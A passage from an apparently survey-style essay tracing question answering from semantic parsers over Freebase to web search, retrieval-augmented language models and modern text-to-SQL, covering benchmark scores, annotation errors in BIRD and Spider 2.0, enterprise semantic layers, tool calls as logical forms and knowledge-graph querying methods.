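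Later results suggest that a parser does not need a built-in grammar. Language models without one reached about 80% on CFQ, and a prompted model solved SCAN almost completely. But the use of small networks trained from scratch does not explain every failure, because fine-tuned language models still fail on longer sequences. A more plausible explanation is that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples teaches a model the limits of that set along with the task. Fu and Liu found evidence for this on CFQ and GeoQuery, where models trained only to imitate correct outputs tended to repeat fragments common in training when they made errors. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which larger models and more data led to generalisation when the training examples covered enough combinations, but also work in which such coverage was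 not always enough.

A weaker argument for grammar is more convincing. The prompts that worked best made the model divide a sentence into parts, interpret each part and combine the results, as a compositional grammar does. The model can do this in ordinary English, without formal rules, but nothing ensures that it divides every sentence correctly.

An explicit grammar does ensure this for the sentences it covers, but it fails on the others, as Zettlemoyer and Collins's parser sometimes did on GeoQuery. Mannekote describes a compromise called NQG-T5, which tries a grammar first and falls back on a neural network when the grammar fails. For most uses, a parser that handles almost any wording and is usually right is more valuable than one that is reliable on a limited range of sentences. The case for an explicit grammar is strongest where a wrong query would have serious consequences and the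 range of questions is narrow enough for its rules to cover.

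## Why did question answering move from databases to text and language models?

Better parsers could not supply facts that the database lacked. Jonathan Berant helped bring semantic parsing to Freebase with SEMPRE, but in *Talking to your virtual assistant about anything* he names the need for a knowledge base as one of the method's main limitations. The web covers far more, although search engines handle complicated questions badly. In 2017 and 2018, Berant and his colleagues tested how well the web could replace the database.

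### A web search against a parser

In *Evaluating Semantic Parsing against a Simple Web-based Question Answering Model*, Talmor, Geva and Berant (2017) reasoned that if questions require a parser, a program that uses only short extracts from web pages should do badly on them. They chose ComplexQuestions, a set of 2,100 questions that other researchers had designed to be harder than WebQuestions, and built WebQA, a program that does not use Freebase.

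WebQA sends the question to Google and keeps the titles and text extracts of the top 100 results. It lists every sequence of one to four words in them, about 5,000 per question, and keeps the 140 that score highest for being frequent in the extracts but rare in other text. A log-linear model, the same kind that SEMPRE used to rank logical forms, then ranks these candidates. Its features include whether the candidate is the right kind of name for a "who" question and whether words from the question occur near it. For "who played the part of billy batts in goodfellas?", Frank Vincent's name appears close to those of the film and the character in several extracts.

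These are the average F1 scores on the 800 test questions:

| System | Source of answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CompQ, the best parser on this test | Freebase | 40.9% |
| STAGG | Freebase | 37.7% |
| WebQA | web extracts | 32.6% |
| WebQA, estimate without wording mismatches | web extracts | 34.4% |

The last row allows for answers such as "yangtze river", which counted as wrong because the answer key had "yangtze".

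WebQA's main problem was that its 140 candidates included the right answer for only 62.7% of the test questions. On those questions it scored 51.9%, against 48.5% for a version of CompQ trained on more data. This comparison favours WebQA because it excludes every question WebQA was bound to fail. It still shows that a crude method could compete with a parser when the web extracts contained the answer.

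The researchers also sorted 100 of the training questions by type. About half concerned a single event with several participants, such as "who played juni in spy kids 4?" Only 7% required chaining relations, as in "who was the grandson of king david's father?", and 9% required finding the largest or most extreme item. WebQA did well on the event questions but poorly on the last two types.

Some of the difficulty that parsers handled so well came from the database rather than the question. Questions about events are complex for a parser partly because Freebase needs an extra entry to store an event such as a marriage or a film role, whereas a web page can name the actor, the character and the film in one sentence. Freebase also has no relation for "wife", so a parser has to combine "spouse" with "female". Talmor and colleagues point out that a system that searches text does not have to learn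 the database's language.

### Splitting a question into searches

Chained questions remained a problem for web search. In *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, Talmor and Berant (2018) broke them into simple questions. Their example is the question of which Euro 2012 host city is also the birthplace of the author of "Without End".

| Simple question | Answers from the web |
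|---|---|
| Author of "Without End"? | Ken Follett, Adam Zagajewski |
| Birthplace of Ken Follett? | Cardiff |
| Birthplace of Adam Zagajewski? | Lviv |
| What cities hosted Euro 2012? | Warsaw, Kiev, Lviv, … |

The program then combines the answers:

({Cardiff} ∪ {Lviv}) ∩ {Warsaw, Kiev, Lviv, …} = {Lviv}

This is still a logical form, but its smallest parts are English questions for a search engine instead of entries in a database. The trained system was simpler than the example and could split a question only once. A neural network chose where to split the question and whether to answer one part first and insert the result into the other, or answer both parts and take the overlap.

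To train and test it, they created ComplexWebQuestions, a set of 34,689 questions. They took SPARQL queries from WebQuestionsSP, automatically made them more complex, and used templates to turn them into stilted English. Crowd workers then rewrote the questions in natural English for an average of 11 cents each. One result was "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?" The automatic process also produced the correct split points for training, so the system still relied on Freebase queries for its training data, although it was meant to work without Freebase.

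The table gives the share of questions for which each system's top answer was correct:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Search for the whole question | 20.8% |
| Split the question when that seems better | 27.5% |
| Always make the better choice, with hindsight | 33.7% |
| A person using Google for up to four minutes | 63.0% |

(The figure for people comes from a sample of 100 development questions.)

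Splitting questions helped, but the system still failed on most of them. On the older ComplexQuestions test, the web approach reached an F1 of 39.7%, just below CompQ's 40.9%. A neural network that judged candidate answers in their context raised the score from 32.6% to 38.6%, and splitting questions at the words "when" and "during" added the other 1.1 points.

Some questions did not suit web search even after being split into simpler ones. A database can find the highest mountain in Europe by sorting mountains by height, but a web system would have to extract a complete list of mountains and their heights. Talmor and Berant instead relied on some page stating the answer. "What countries are not in the OECD?" is harder because it requires listing every country and removing the members. Talmor and Berant planned to connect their system to tables and knowledge bases for such questions, so they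 treated the web as an addition to the database.

### Reading, remembering and retrieving

The 2017 question-answering system DrQA used Wikipedia as its only source. Chen, Fisch and colleagues argue in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) that knowledge bases are incomplete and have fixed schemas, and that these limits had led researchers back to raw text.

DrQA has two parts. The retriever compares the words and word pairs in the question with those in about 5 million articles, gives more weight to rare ones, and returns the five best matches. The reader, a neural network, converts the question and each word of the articles into lists of numbers. It then estimates how likely each word is to begin the answer and how likely each is to end it. The answer is the stretch of text from word i to word j with the highest value of

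P_start(i) × P_end(j)

where j is at most 15 words after i. For "What part of the atom did Chadwick discover?", the article "Atom" contains a sentence about James Chadwick and the neutron, and the reader has to pick out "neutron". It needs no relation for discoveries and no entry for Chadwick.

The reader was trained mainly on SQuAD, a set of more than 87,000 questions people had written about particular Wikipedia paragraphs. Given the right paragraph, it found the exact answer to 69.5% of SQuAD's development questions. When it had to search all of Wikipedia, the figure fell to 27.1%.

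Language models made it possible to leave out the search as well. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, used Google's T5, which learns by filling gaps in text. Given "President Franklin D. Roosevelt was ___ in January 1882", it should write "born". A network that learns to do this well over a large collection of text also stores many facts in its weights. The researchers then trained T5 on questions and answers without giving it any documents. This is called *closed-book* question answering, after closed-book exams.

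Larger versions of T5 recalled more facts, and the score on WebQuestions rose from 27.9% with 220 million weights to 37.2% with 11 billion. Further training on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates removed brought the best version to 42.8%. But the method doesn't show where an answer came from, and T5 produced realistic-looking wrong answers when it was uncertain. There was also no direct way to correct a fact in its weights.

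GPT-3 did not need separate training on the questions. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), GPT-3 scored 14.4% on WebQuestions with no examples in its prompt, 25.3% with one example and 41.5% with several. A few examples can't teach a model many facts, so the increase probably came mostly from showing GPT-3 what kind of answer to give.

*Retrieval-augmented generation* combines the two approaches by fetching passages for a language model to use. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, divided Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network converts each passage into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the question. The better two lists match, the higher the probability p(z | x) that passage z is relevant to question x. A language model then estimates the probability of an answer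 y given the question and each passage, and the system adds up the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the few best passages. Suppose there are two, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the model gives the answer "neutron" a probability of 0.8 with the first and 0.1 with the second. The total is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

During this training, nobody has to label the right passage. Training makes the correct answers more probable, which also teaches the question network to favour passages that lead to them. Because some of the facts are in the passages, engineers can update those facts by replacing the collection. The model can also use what is in its weights. On another test, Natural Questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

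### Comparing the scores

Researchers usually score these text systems by *exact match*, which counts an answer as right if it matches an accepted answer word for word, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation. They usually score knowledge-base systems by F1 over the whole set of answers. Either measure can give a higher score than the other.

A system that returns only one of a question's three correct answers gets full marks under exact match but an F1 of 0.5, because its answer is right but two others are missing. This matters on WebQuestions, where questions have an average of 2.4 accepted answers. But exact match rejects "yangtze river" if the accepted answer is "yangtze", while a parser that finds the right Freebase entry automatically has the right name. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of T5's supposedly wrong answers on Natural Questions and found that only 62% were clearly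 wrong. The others were correct answers in different words, correct answers missing from the key, or responses to questions that nobody could answer without more context.

STAGG's F1 of 52.5% on WebQuestions therefore can't be set beside the 45.5% exact match of retrieval-augmented generation. A fairer comparison comes from Oğuz, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *UniK-QA*, who obtained the answers of a Freebase system from 2016 and scored them by exact match. They also tested their own system with different sources of information. The table lists exact-match scores on WebQuestions:

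| System | Source of answers | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| DrQA, 2017 | Wikipedia | 20.7% |
| YodaQA | Freebase, Wikipedia and other sources | 39.8% |
| GPT-3, several examples, 2020 | its own weights | 41.5% |
| T5, best version, 2020 | its own weights | 42.8% |
| Retrieval-augmented generation, 2020 | Wikipedia and its own weights | 45.5% |
| UniK-QA, text only | Wikipedia | 50.6% |
| Freebase system from 2016 | Freebase | 55.1% |
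| UniK-QA, knowledge base only | Freebase | 55.6% |
| UniK-QA, all sources | Freebase and Wikipedia, including tables | 57.8% |

Researchers were moving to text and language models even though no system that relied on text or a model's weights had caught up with the 2016 Freebase system on WebQuestions. So something other than better results on that test must explain the move.

### Which causes mattered most?

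Coverage is the best-supported explanation for the move to text. UniK-QA turns each fact in a knowledge base into a short piece of text and gives it to the same kind of reader that it uses for Wikipedia. Its scores therefore show the effect of changing the source while the method stays almost the same:

| Questions | Text only | Knowledge base only | Text and tables | Text, tables and knowledge base |
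|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 50.6% | 55.6% | 50.2% | 57.8% |
| Natural Questions | 49.0% | 27.9% | 54.1% | 54.0% |
| TriviaQA | 64.0% | 35.4% | 65.1% | 64.1% |
| CuratedTREC | 54.3% | 32.4% | 53.9% | 55.3% |

The knowledge base scored higher than text only on WebQuestions, whose answers came from Freebase. Natural Questions has the opposite bias, because its answers came from Wikipedia articles. TriviaQA is a better test of coverage, since its questions come from quiz websites. Text scored almost 29 points higher than the knowledge base on it. Adding Freebase to Wikidata raised the knowledge-base score on TriviaQA from 35.4% to 41.5%, still far below the text score. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, adding a knowledge base did not improve a system that already had text and tables.

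Even on WebQuestions, the knowledge base lost its advantage when Oğuz and colleagues trained one system on all four sets of questions and replaced Freebase with Wikidata. The knowledge-base version scored 43.3% on WebQuestions, and the text version scored 45.0%. Developers of a general question-answering service cannot choose the questions to suit a database, so they would have had good reason to start with text.

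The tests also barely measured the abilities that text systems gave up. By turning a knowledge base into text, UniK-QA loses the ability to return every answer to a question and to follow a chain of facts. The UniK-QA paper acknowledges that this had little effect on its scores, because exact match largely ignores multiple answers and most of the questions need only one piece of information. A test with more questions about totals, rankings and exceptions would have made the move to text look less attractive, though the databases would still have lacked the missing facts.

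Memorisation inflated the scores too. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that 27.5% of a sample of WebQuestions test questions had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training data. A program that found the most similar training question and repeated its answer scored 26.4%, more than DrQA. Retrieval-augmented generation scored 81.0% on the repeated questions but only 21.1% on questions whose answers did not occur in training. T5 scored 82.1% and 22.0%. Part of that gap may reflect difficulty, since answers that never occur in training tend to be rarer. The study did not test semantic parsers, but they had trained on the same questions and could also have benefited from the repetition.

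The cost of labels is a weaker explanation. Systems like DrQA also needed tens of thousands of labelled questions, and the work on WebQuestionsSP had suggested that queries were cheaper to collect than people had assumed. But a parser needed new labelled examples for each new database, whereas a model that read text could use new documents without any. GPT-3 further reduced the number of examples needed, to a handful in a prompt.

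DrQA and other specialised reading systems also lost their place, which coverage cannot explain. The more likely reason is that one language model could do the work of many separate systems. GPT-3 came close to the specialised text systems on WebQuestions without any training for the task, and the same model could translate, summarise and write code. The evidence for this explanation is mostly testimony. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers, including Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania, who tried GPT-3 on the topics of his students' dissertations. He felt he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Thomas McCoy of Yale recalled that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had eliminated "entire types of research, not just specific projects".

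### What semantic-parsing researchers made of it

In *Podcast episode*, Potts (2022) interviewed Percy Liang, whose work on learning from answers had shaped semantic parsing. Liang said he had been "very much a skeptic" about language models, partly because he was used to the more formal and principled methods of semantic parsing. The test scores of BERT, an earlier model, had impressed him, but GPT-3 changed his mind because it could learn new tasks from its prompt. "It was with reluctance that I kind of got dragged into this," he said. By the time of the interview, he was running a Stanford research centre devoted to such models and giving them his full attention.

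He still found "something fundamentally dissatisfying and missing" in models without a basis in logic, which are never correct by construction. He gave practical reasons for working on them anyway: there was more uncertainty, more room for progress, and an urgent need to control their power.

Liang's account is good evidence of what attracted a leading researcher to language models, but not of when he left semantic parsing. In an interview with the AI company Imbue, he said he had spent the years before GPT-3 studying how neural networks with excellent test scores failed in unfamiliar situations. GPT-3 drew him away from that work, and he was talking about breaking models, not parsing, when he said it was "not where the action is".

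Raymond Mooney, who built CHILL with John Zelle, is more critical. He told Quanta Magazine that the transformer, the 2017 network design behind BERT, T5 and GPT-3, is "not conceptually the right model for how to process language", though he acknowledges he had not realised that such a model "could do amazing things" when trained on enough data. Anna Rogers, a computational linguist in Copenhagen, doubts that there was a fundamental change. She argues that since about 2013 the field has relied on one principle, which is to learn from large amounts of text and apply the result to other tasks.

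There appears to be no published count of semantic-parsing papers or workshops by year, so the size of the decline is unknown. Because language research as a whole was growing, semantic parsing could have lost much of its share of attention without producing fewer papers. Zhang and colleagues found roughly 30 papers on Freebase questions from 2023 to 2025, so this work continued after ChatGPT's release.

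Individual careers give a rough picture of the change. Wen-tau Yih, who led the work on STAGG and the labelled queries of WebQuestionsSP, had by 2020 co-authored the paper on retrieval-augmented generation and *UniK-QA*. Liang told Potts that he expected the new models to make semantic parsers better.

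## How well do language models now write database queries?

Liang expected language models to improve semantic parsers, and in text-to-SQL they have. Database interfaces had been out of fashion since the 1990s, but Koutrika (2024), in *Natural Language Data Interfaces*, reports an explosion of work on them after 2017. Question answering was moving to text at the time, but text could not replace databases such as a company's sales records, which are not on the web or in a language model's weights. The new work came directly from semantic parsing. According to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, the website of a current benchmark, the original Spider dataset belonged to a series of challenges in "Semantic Parsing and Text-to-SQL".

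### From a question to a query

Many text-to-SQL systems send a question through several steps, most with a separate call to a language model. *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, a 2026 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the usual design. Its examples include the question "How much money on average does Lucas Wyldbore spend on book orders?"

The system first selects the relevant tables and columns, sometimes from thousands. For this question it needs a table of orders, with the customer's name, and a table of items, with the price of each book in an order. This step, called *schema linking*, resembles matching words to relations, which was so difficult for Freebase parsers.

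A language model then drafts several candidate queries. A correct one, slightly simplified, is:

```
SELECT AVG(total)
FROM (SELECT SUM(price) AS total
      FROM orders JOIN items
        ON orders.order_id = items.order_id
      WHERE customer = 'Lucas Wyldbore'
      GROUP BY orders.order_id);
```

JOIN combines rows from the two tables that have the same order number. The inner query adds up the prices in each order, and the outer query averages the totals.

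Next, the system executes the drafts. If one of them looks for the prices in the orders table, which has no price column, the database returns an error, and the model uses the error message to repair the query.

Finally, the system chooses among the candidate queries, often by a vote. It groups them by their results and picks one from the largest group. Suppose Wyldbore placed two orders, one for books at $10 and $20 and another for a book at $30. The query above returns $30, the average of the two totals. A candidate that averages the prices of individual books returns $20, so it loses the vote if most candidates are right.

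In the actual database, each of his orders contains only one book, so both queries return the same amount and neither execution nor voting can separate them. The wrong query is a spurious logical form, and it causes the same problem in training that such forms caused in learning from answers. Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning, which normally rewards a model whenever its query returns the same result as the reference query. In a pilot run, 32.8% of these rewards went to queries that were not equivalent to the reference. The researchers then reduced the reward if a solver could show that the two queries would give different results on some other database. Pasupat and Liang had used invented tables for the same purpose ten years earlier.

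The trained model, ReViSQL-K2.6, has no separate steps for selecting tables or repairing errors, but it can exchange up to five messages with the database before producing its final query.

### What each benchmark added

WikiSQL (2017) was large enough to train the first big neural text-to-SQL models. But its questions each concern a single table and never need one query inside another, as *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) points out, so WikiSQL has no questions like the one about book orders.

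Spider followed in 2018 with 10,181 questions about 200 databases. Its queries can combine several tables, and systems have to answer questions about databases that were not in their training data. Spider therefore tests whether an interface works on a new database, which was the goal of TEAM's designers.

The databases in BIRD, from 2023, are much larger and contain the untidy values common in real records. Many of its 12,751 questions come with a note of outside knowledge. One example in *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* is a note that only the owner of an account can take out a loan, so the system should look for accounts of type "OWNER". BIRD also separately scores how efficiently the queries run.

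Spider 2.0 uses databases from real business applications, often with more than 1,000 columns, and some of its queries exceed 100 lines. One version, Spider 2.0-Snow, has 547 questions for the cloud database Snowflake.

Newer benchmarks include requests that leave out information a system needs to interpret them. *BIRD-INTERACT* has 600 tasks with ambiguous requests and follow-up questions, and a system can ask a simulated user what a request means. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,066 questions from company records with long documents about the company's reporting rules.

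| Benchmark | Leading score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | 91.2% (2025) | – |
| BIRD | 82% (August 2026) | 92.96% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 90.31% (May 2026) | – |
| EntSQL, with documents | 15.9% (June 2026) | 46.2% on a sample |

BIRD's human score comes from data engineers and database students. The best system on BIRD's leaderboard scored 36% in February 2023, using Codex, and 72% in July 2024. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) then reported 81.67%, and the record hardly moved over the following year. BIRD ranks single models separately from multi-step systems. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports that the best single-model score in June 2026 was 80.04%, compared with about 73% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

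Progress on Spider 2.0 was faster. *Spider 2.0* (Lei, 2025) reported that a system using OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the original tasks, but scored 91.2% on Spider and 73.0% on BIRD. The 90.31% on Spider 2.0-Snow calls for some caution because it comes from a company's product, Native mini, and the highest entry for which the leaderboard cites a paper scored 63.80%. The benchmark's creators also published the correct answers in December 2024 so that developers could test their own systems, which makes it easier to tune a system to these questions.

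### Errors in the reference queries

All these scores depend on reference queries, and many of those are wrong. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, examined 498 BIRD questions and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries. An AI agent looked for problems, and human experts checked its reports and searched for similar cases. They found errors in 52.8% of the BIRD examples and 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples:

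| Problem | Example | BIRD | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | It includes boundary values that the question excludes | 77 | 37 |
| The query misuses the data | It counts school districts as schools | 152 | 44 |
| The outside knowledge is wrong | It includes kindergarten in "grades 1 through 12" | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | Two tables have a column for the diagnosis | 78 | 18 |

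(Some examples have more than one problem.)

The errors vary in seriousness. One reference query in Spider 2.0-Snow swaps latitude and longitude, so it searches the wrong part of the world. Seven others change quotation marks in a way the question doesn't mention, and a system has to make the same change to get any credit. Even a reasonable question can have several right answers. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that "a list of customers" could mean their names, their ID numbers or both, but most scoring software accepts only one version.

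Jin and colleagues measured the effect on rankings by taking 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, correcting 48 of them, and running 16 systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, moving from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second place to eleventh. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order.

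A sample of 100 is too small to establish which system is best, since each question counts for a full percentage point. But before the corrections, the ranking on this sample matched the ranking on the full development set fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain such large changes. The researchers revised examples until they and their agent agreed. The agent used an OpenAI model, so the corrected version could also favour systems that interpret questions as that model does.

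Benchmark scores may considerably understate how well language models write database queries, because some of the labels are wrong. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026), an audit by Google researchers, found that flawed labels caused over two-thirds of one system's apparent failures on Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark.

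The errors also affect training. Thinking Machines found at least one flaw in 61.1% of a sample of about 2,500 BIRD training examples. A model trained on a corrected set did 14% better on Spider 2.0-Snow than the same model trained on the original BIRD data.

On a corrected version of the 498 BIRD questions, ReViSQL-K2.6 scored 91.37% with one attempt and 92.97% when it chose by vote among 16 attempts. Thinking Machines presents the higher score as the first to exceed the human score of 92.96%. The margin is less than one question, and the people had answered different questions with uncorrected labels. If errors are anywhere near as common in BIRD's hidden test set, people would have lost marks for some correct queries, so it is unclear what the human score measures. Jin and Choi, who led the audit, also helped to develop ReViSQL, so an independent test would be useful. Still, the result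 makes it likely that a well-trained model can match skilled people on questions like BIRD's when the notes supply the missing knowledge.

### Why company databases are harder

That condition often fails in companies. The 2024 benchmark BEAVER uses queries from private company databases. According to *Never the Number* (2026), standard language models scored about zero on it, and the best reached only a few percent even when given the right tables and columns. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization for Multi-Agent Natural Language to Code* (2026) summarises BEAVER's explanation that the databases are more complicated than public ones, the questions need many joins and nested queries, and the models could not train on private data.

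EntSQL gives newer evidence and helps to separate these causes. Liao and colleagues had human experts and Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, write queries for the same 212 questions:

| Information supplied with the question | Claude Code | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Database schema | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Schema and long business document | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| Schema and the relevant rules only | 20.3% | 84.0% |

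Without the rules, even experts failed on two-thirds of the questions, so the questions and schema left out much of the necessary information. But the agent still got only 20.3% right with the rules, so missing information doesn't explain all of its failures. The queries are long, and across all 1,066 questions the agent's accuracy with the rules fell from 33.8% on the shortest queries to 10.4% on the longest. Faulty labels can't explain most of the gap, because the experts' results matched the reference in 84% of cases. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not the strongest model available by late 2026, and nobody had trained it for this task the way Thinking Machines trained ReViSQL for BIRD.

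Companies also use different versions of SQL. *Dial* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which the system behind *Agentar-Scale-SQL* was asked for the ten highest-paid employees and wrote "LIMIT 10", which works in several databases but causes an error in Oracle's. *PolySQL* (2026) reports that 16 models lost 10.1% of their accuracy when they wrote for company databases instead of SQLite, the small database system that many benchmarks use.

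A system can often repair an error like the one in Oracle because the database reports it. The more common errors produce no message. In *PolySQL*'s analysis, 61.2% of errors involved the wrong rows, joins or logic, and only 9.0% involved tables or columns that did not exist.

Some of these errors occur because the same term means different things to different users. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025), an account of LinkedIn's internal system, gives the example of "click-through rate", which means one thing to an employee who works on notifications and another to one who works on search. Table names and a knowledge of English are not enough to determine which meaning the user intends.

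### Business definitions and the 1980s

One remedy is a *semantic layer*, a curated set of definitions that connects business terms to the database. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) describes one for car dealerships. Its entry for service revenue gives the formula and excludes warranty repairs. Another entry requires repairs to be counted by repair order, because an order with three lines of work would otherwise count three times. The layer also lists which tables a query may join.

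Even a short set of definitions can make models much more accurate. Pillai cites an experiment with 100 questions about a retail database, where a hand-written document of roughly 700 words raised the accuracy of three language models by 17 to 23 points. With the document, the differences among the models were no longer statistically significant. BIRD's notes have a similar effect. An IBM system scored 67.9% with them in May 2024 and 57.1% without them.

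GROUND also enforces its definitions. Before a query runs, a program checks it for the approved formula, the required filters and the limits on what the user may see. If it finds violations, it lists them for the model, which can revise the query up to three times. In Pillai's tests, no query that passed through this process broke the rules on filters or access. A version that only put the definitions in the prompt broke the access rules on 35–47% of questions.

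The second version never received the access rules, so that comparison can't show whether enforcing the rules works better than stating them. Pillai also used the same checks to approve queries and to score them. The checks could not make the model reliably refuse a request for a figure that nobody had defined.

Writing a semantic layer resembles the set-up that made the interfaces of the 1980s so expensive. According to Koutrika, many of those systems had general grammar rules but needed a new dictionary and a new mapping to the data for each application.

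Systems again need a hand-written mapping to the database, but they no longer need most of the dictionary. The language model already handles ordinary English, so nobody has to list the nouns and verbs that users might type or explain how "cover" behaves in the passive, as TEAM required. There is much less to write, and the writer needs to know the business rather than linguistics.

Software may take over some of the remaining work. Lian, Li and colleagues report in *CoeusBI* that commercial semantic layers still depend mainly on manual configuration. In their own system, which thousands of people at the Chinese company Baidu use every day, an AI agent combines tables in advance so that later queries need no joins. An agent can work out from the data how two tables fit together, but not whether the company wants warranty repairs to count as revenue, because that is a decision that may not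 be recorded anywhere. Manual configuration is therefore still needed mainly where the database and the language leave a choice open.

### Is a tool call a logical form?

Text-to-SQL is semantic parsing by definition. A broader claim is that semantic parsing also survives in *tool use*, in which a language model calls functions that a developer has provided. The model writes the name of a function and its arguments in a fixed format, which constrained decoding can enforce. Other software runs the function and returns the result to the model. Liang's example from 2016, "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow", might become:

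```
cancel_meetings(date="2026-12-06", after="16:00")
```

The call formally expresses what the user wants, so it is a meaning representation. A calendar program can execute it, so it is also a logical form.

Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *OmniRetrieval*, use a framework that matches the older one almost part for part. Given a question q and a description c of a data source b, a language model writes a query

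q̂ = Generate(q, c)

and the source's own software returns

Exec(b, q̂)

In semantic parsing terms, Generate is the parser, Exec is the executor, and Exec's output is the denotation. The same model writes SQL for tables and SPARQL for knowledge bases. Accuracy, averaged over five models and four kinds of source, was 62% when the system was told which source to use and 44% when it also had to choose among 309 sources.

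One of the four kinds of source is a collection of text, which a search engine can search using the user's question unchanged. That query is an English sentence rather than a formal expression of its meaning, so only some tool calls are logical forms.

Some systems keep a separate logical form between the English and the SQL, as TEAM did. *SpatialSQL* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Find all hospitals within 2 km of Brooklyn Public Library". The system first identifies a type of facility (hospital), a landmark (the library) and a relation between them (WithinDistance, 2 km), then writes SQL that measures the distance.

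The first argument against calling all this semantic parsing is that a language model doesn't need a theory of meaning like Montague's to write a function call. The developer chose the function's name and arguments for convenience, without analysing English, and no grammar determines which sentences should lead to which calls.

This objection excludes too much. The neural parsers of 2016 had no grammar either, and their developers still called them semantic parsers. Even LUNAR's CONTAIN was a procedure that Woods had named for the programmers' convenience. The usual definition of semantic parsing concerns a system's output, whatever its method.

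The objection that much of the work happens outside the call is harder to answer. The agent in the audit by Jin and colleagues has a function called execute_query and can take up to 30 steps to check one example. Each query tests a single detail, such as whether a column separates schools from districts, and none expresses the whole question of whether the reference query is right. The agent connects the results by reasoning in English, and it also writes its verdict in English. In LUNAR, a single program expressed the entire question about plagioclase, and running it produced the answer. An agent may write dozens of logical forms, none of which has the answer to the user's question as its denotation.

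The claim that semantic parsing survived is therefore right for text-to-SQL and for single calls that capture a complete request, but misleading for agents that work in many steps. These agents use semantic parsing for parts of a task and leave the overall meaning of the request in ordinary language.

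## Are knowledge bases still worth querying?

Much of what a public knowledge base holds about films or politicians is also on the web and in language models' weights, unlike a company's sales records. Zhang and colleagues, who audited WebQuestionsSP, also tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on FreeBaseQA, another Freebase test. It answered 90.4% of the questions correctly without access to Freebase. A public knowledge base is therefore useful mainly for questions that a model can't answer from memory.

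Language models now use knowledge bases in three ways. A model can write a full query, read a batch of facts from around an entity, or walk through the graph one step at a time.

### One question, three methods

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives the example "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" Answering it requires two steps from the award, first to its winners and then to the directors they worked with, and a separate check of the directors' nationality.

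A parser turns the whole question into one query. With simplified names, it is:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?director
WHERE {
  :BestActorOscar :winner ?actor .
  ?actor :workedWith ?director .
  ?director :nationality :UnitedStates .
}
```

The executor checks every winner and every director, however many there are, but one wrong relation can ruin the result. *KERAG* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which of J. K. Rowling's books are related to magic. A query for books with the topic "magic" may return nothing, because the books have no "topic" entry or mention magic only in a description.

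Their system, KERAG, retrieves facts for a language model to read instead. For the Oscar question, it would start at the award and collect the winners, their directors and the directors' nationalities, leaving out only clearly irrelevant relations, such as birthdays. The language model would then find the answer in those facts. The method doesn't need the exact relation in advance, but it can retrieve far too much to read, since a popular entity can have about 2 million facts. The model also has to do the matching and filtering that an executor does mechanically. On one test, KERAG retrieved the necessary facts for 96.7% of the questions but answered only 75.7% of those correctly.

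An agent that walks the graph would look up the award's relations, choose "winner" and get a list of 97 actors. Following all of them takes a lot of computation, so it might keep three and miss every director who worked only with the other 94. Some Freebase entries also have no readable name, so the agent may see "m.0f4vbz" instead of "Adrien Brody" and skip him. At the end, it may judge the directors' nationalities from memory and wrongly include Tom Hooper, who is British.

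Liu and colleagues' own system, CCoR, avoids these errors by choosing relations instead of actors. It explores the graph until it finds a path from the award to the directors, finds a second path for nationality, and combines the two in a single SPARQL query, which is a full logical form. With GPT-4.1-mini, CCoR's F1 on ComplexWebQuestions was 57.8%. Two agents that follow entities scored 41–42% with the same model, and the model without a graph scored 32–35%. CCoR's score fell to 52.0% when the researchers left conditions such as nationality to the model's judgement.

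### A parser with a language model as backup

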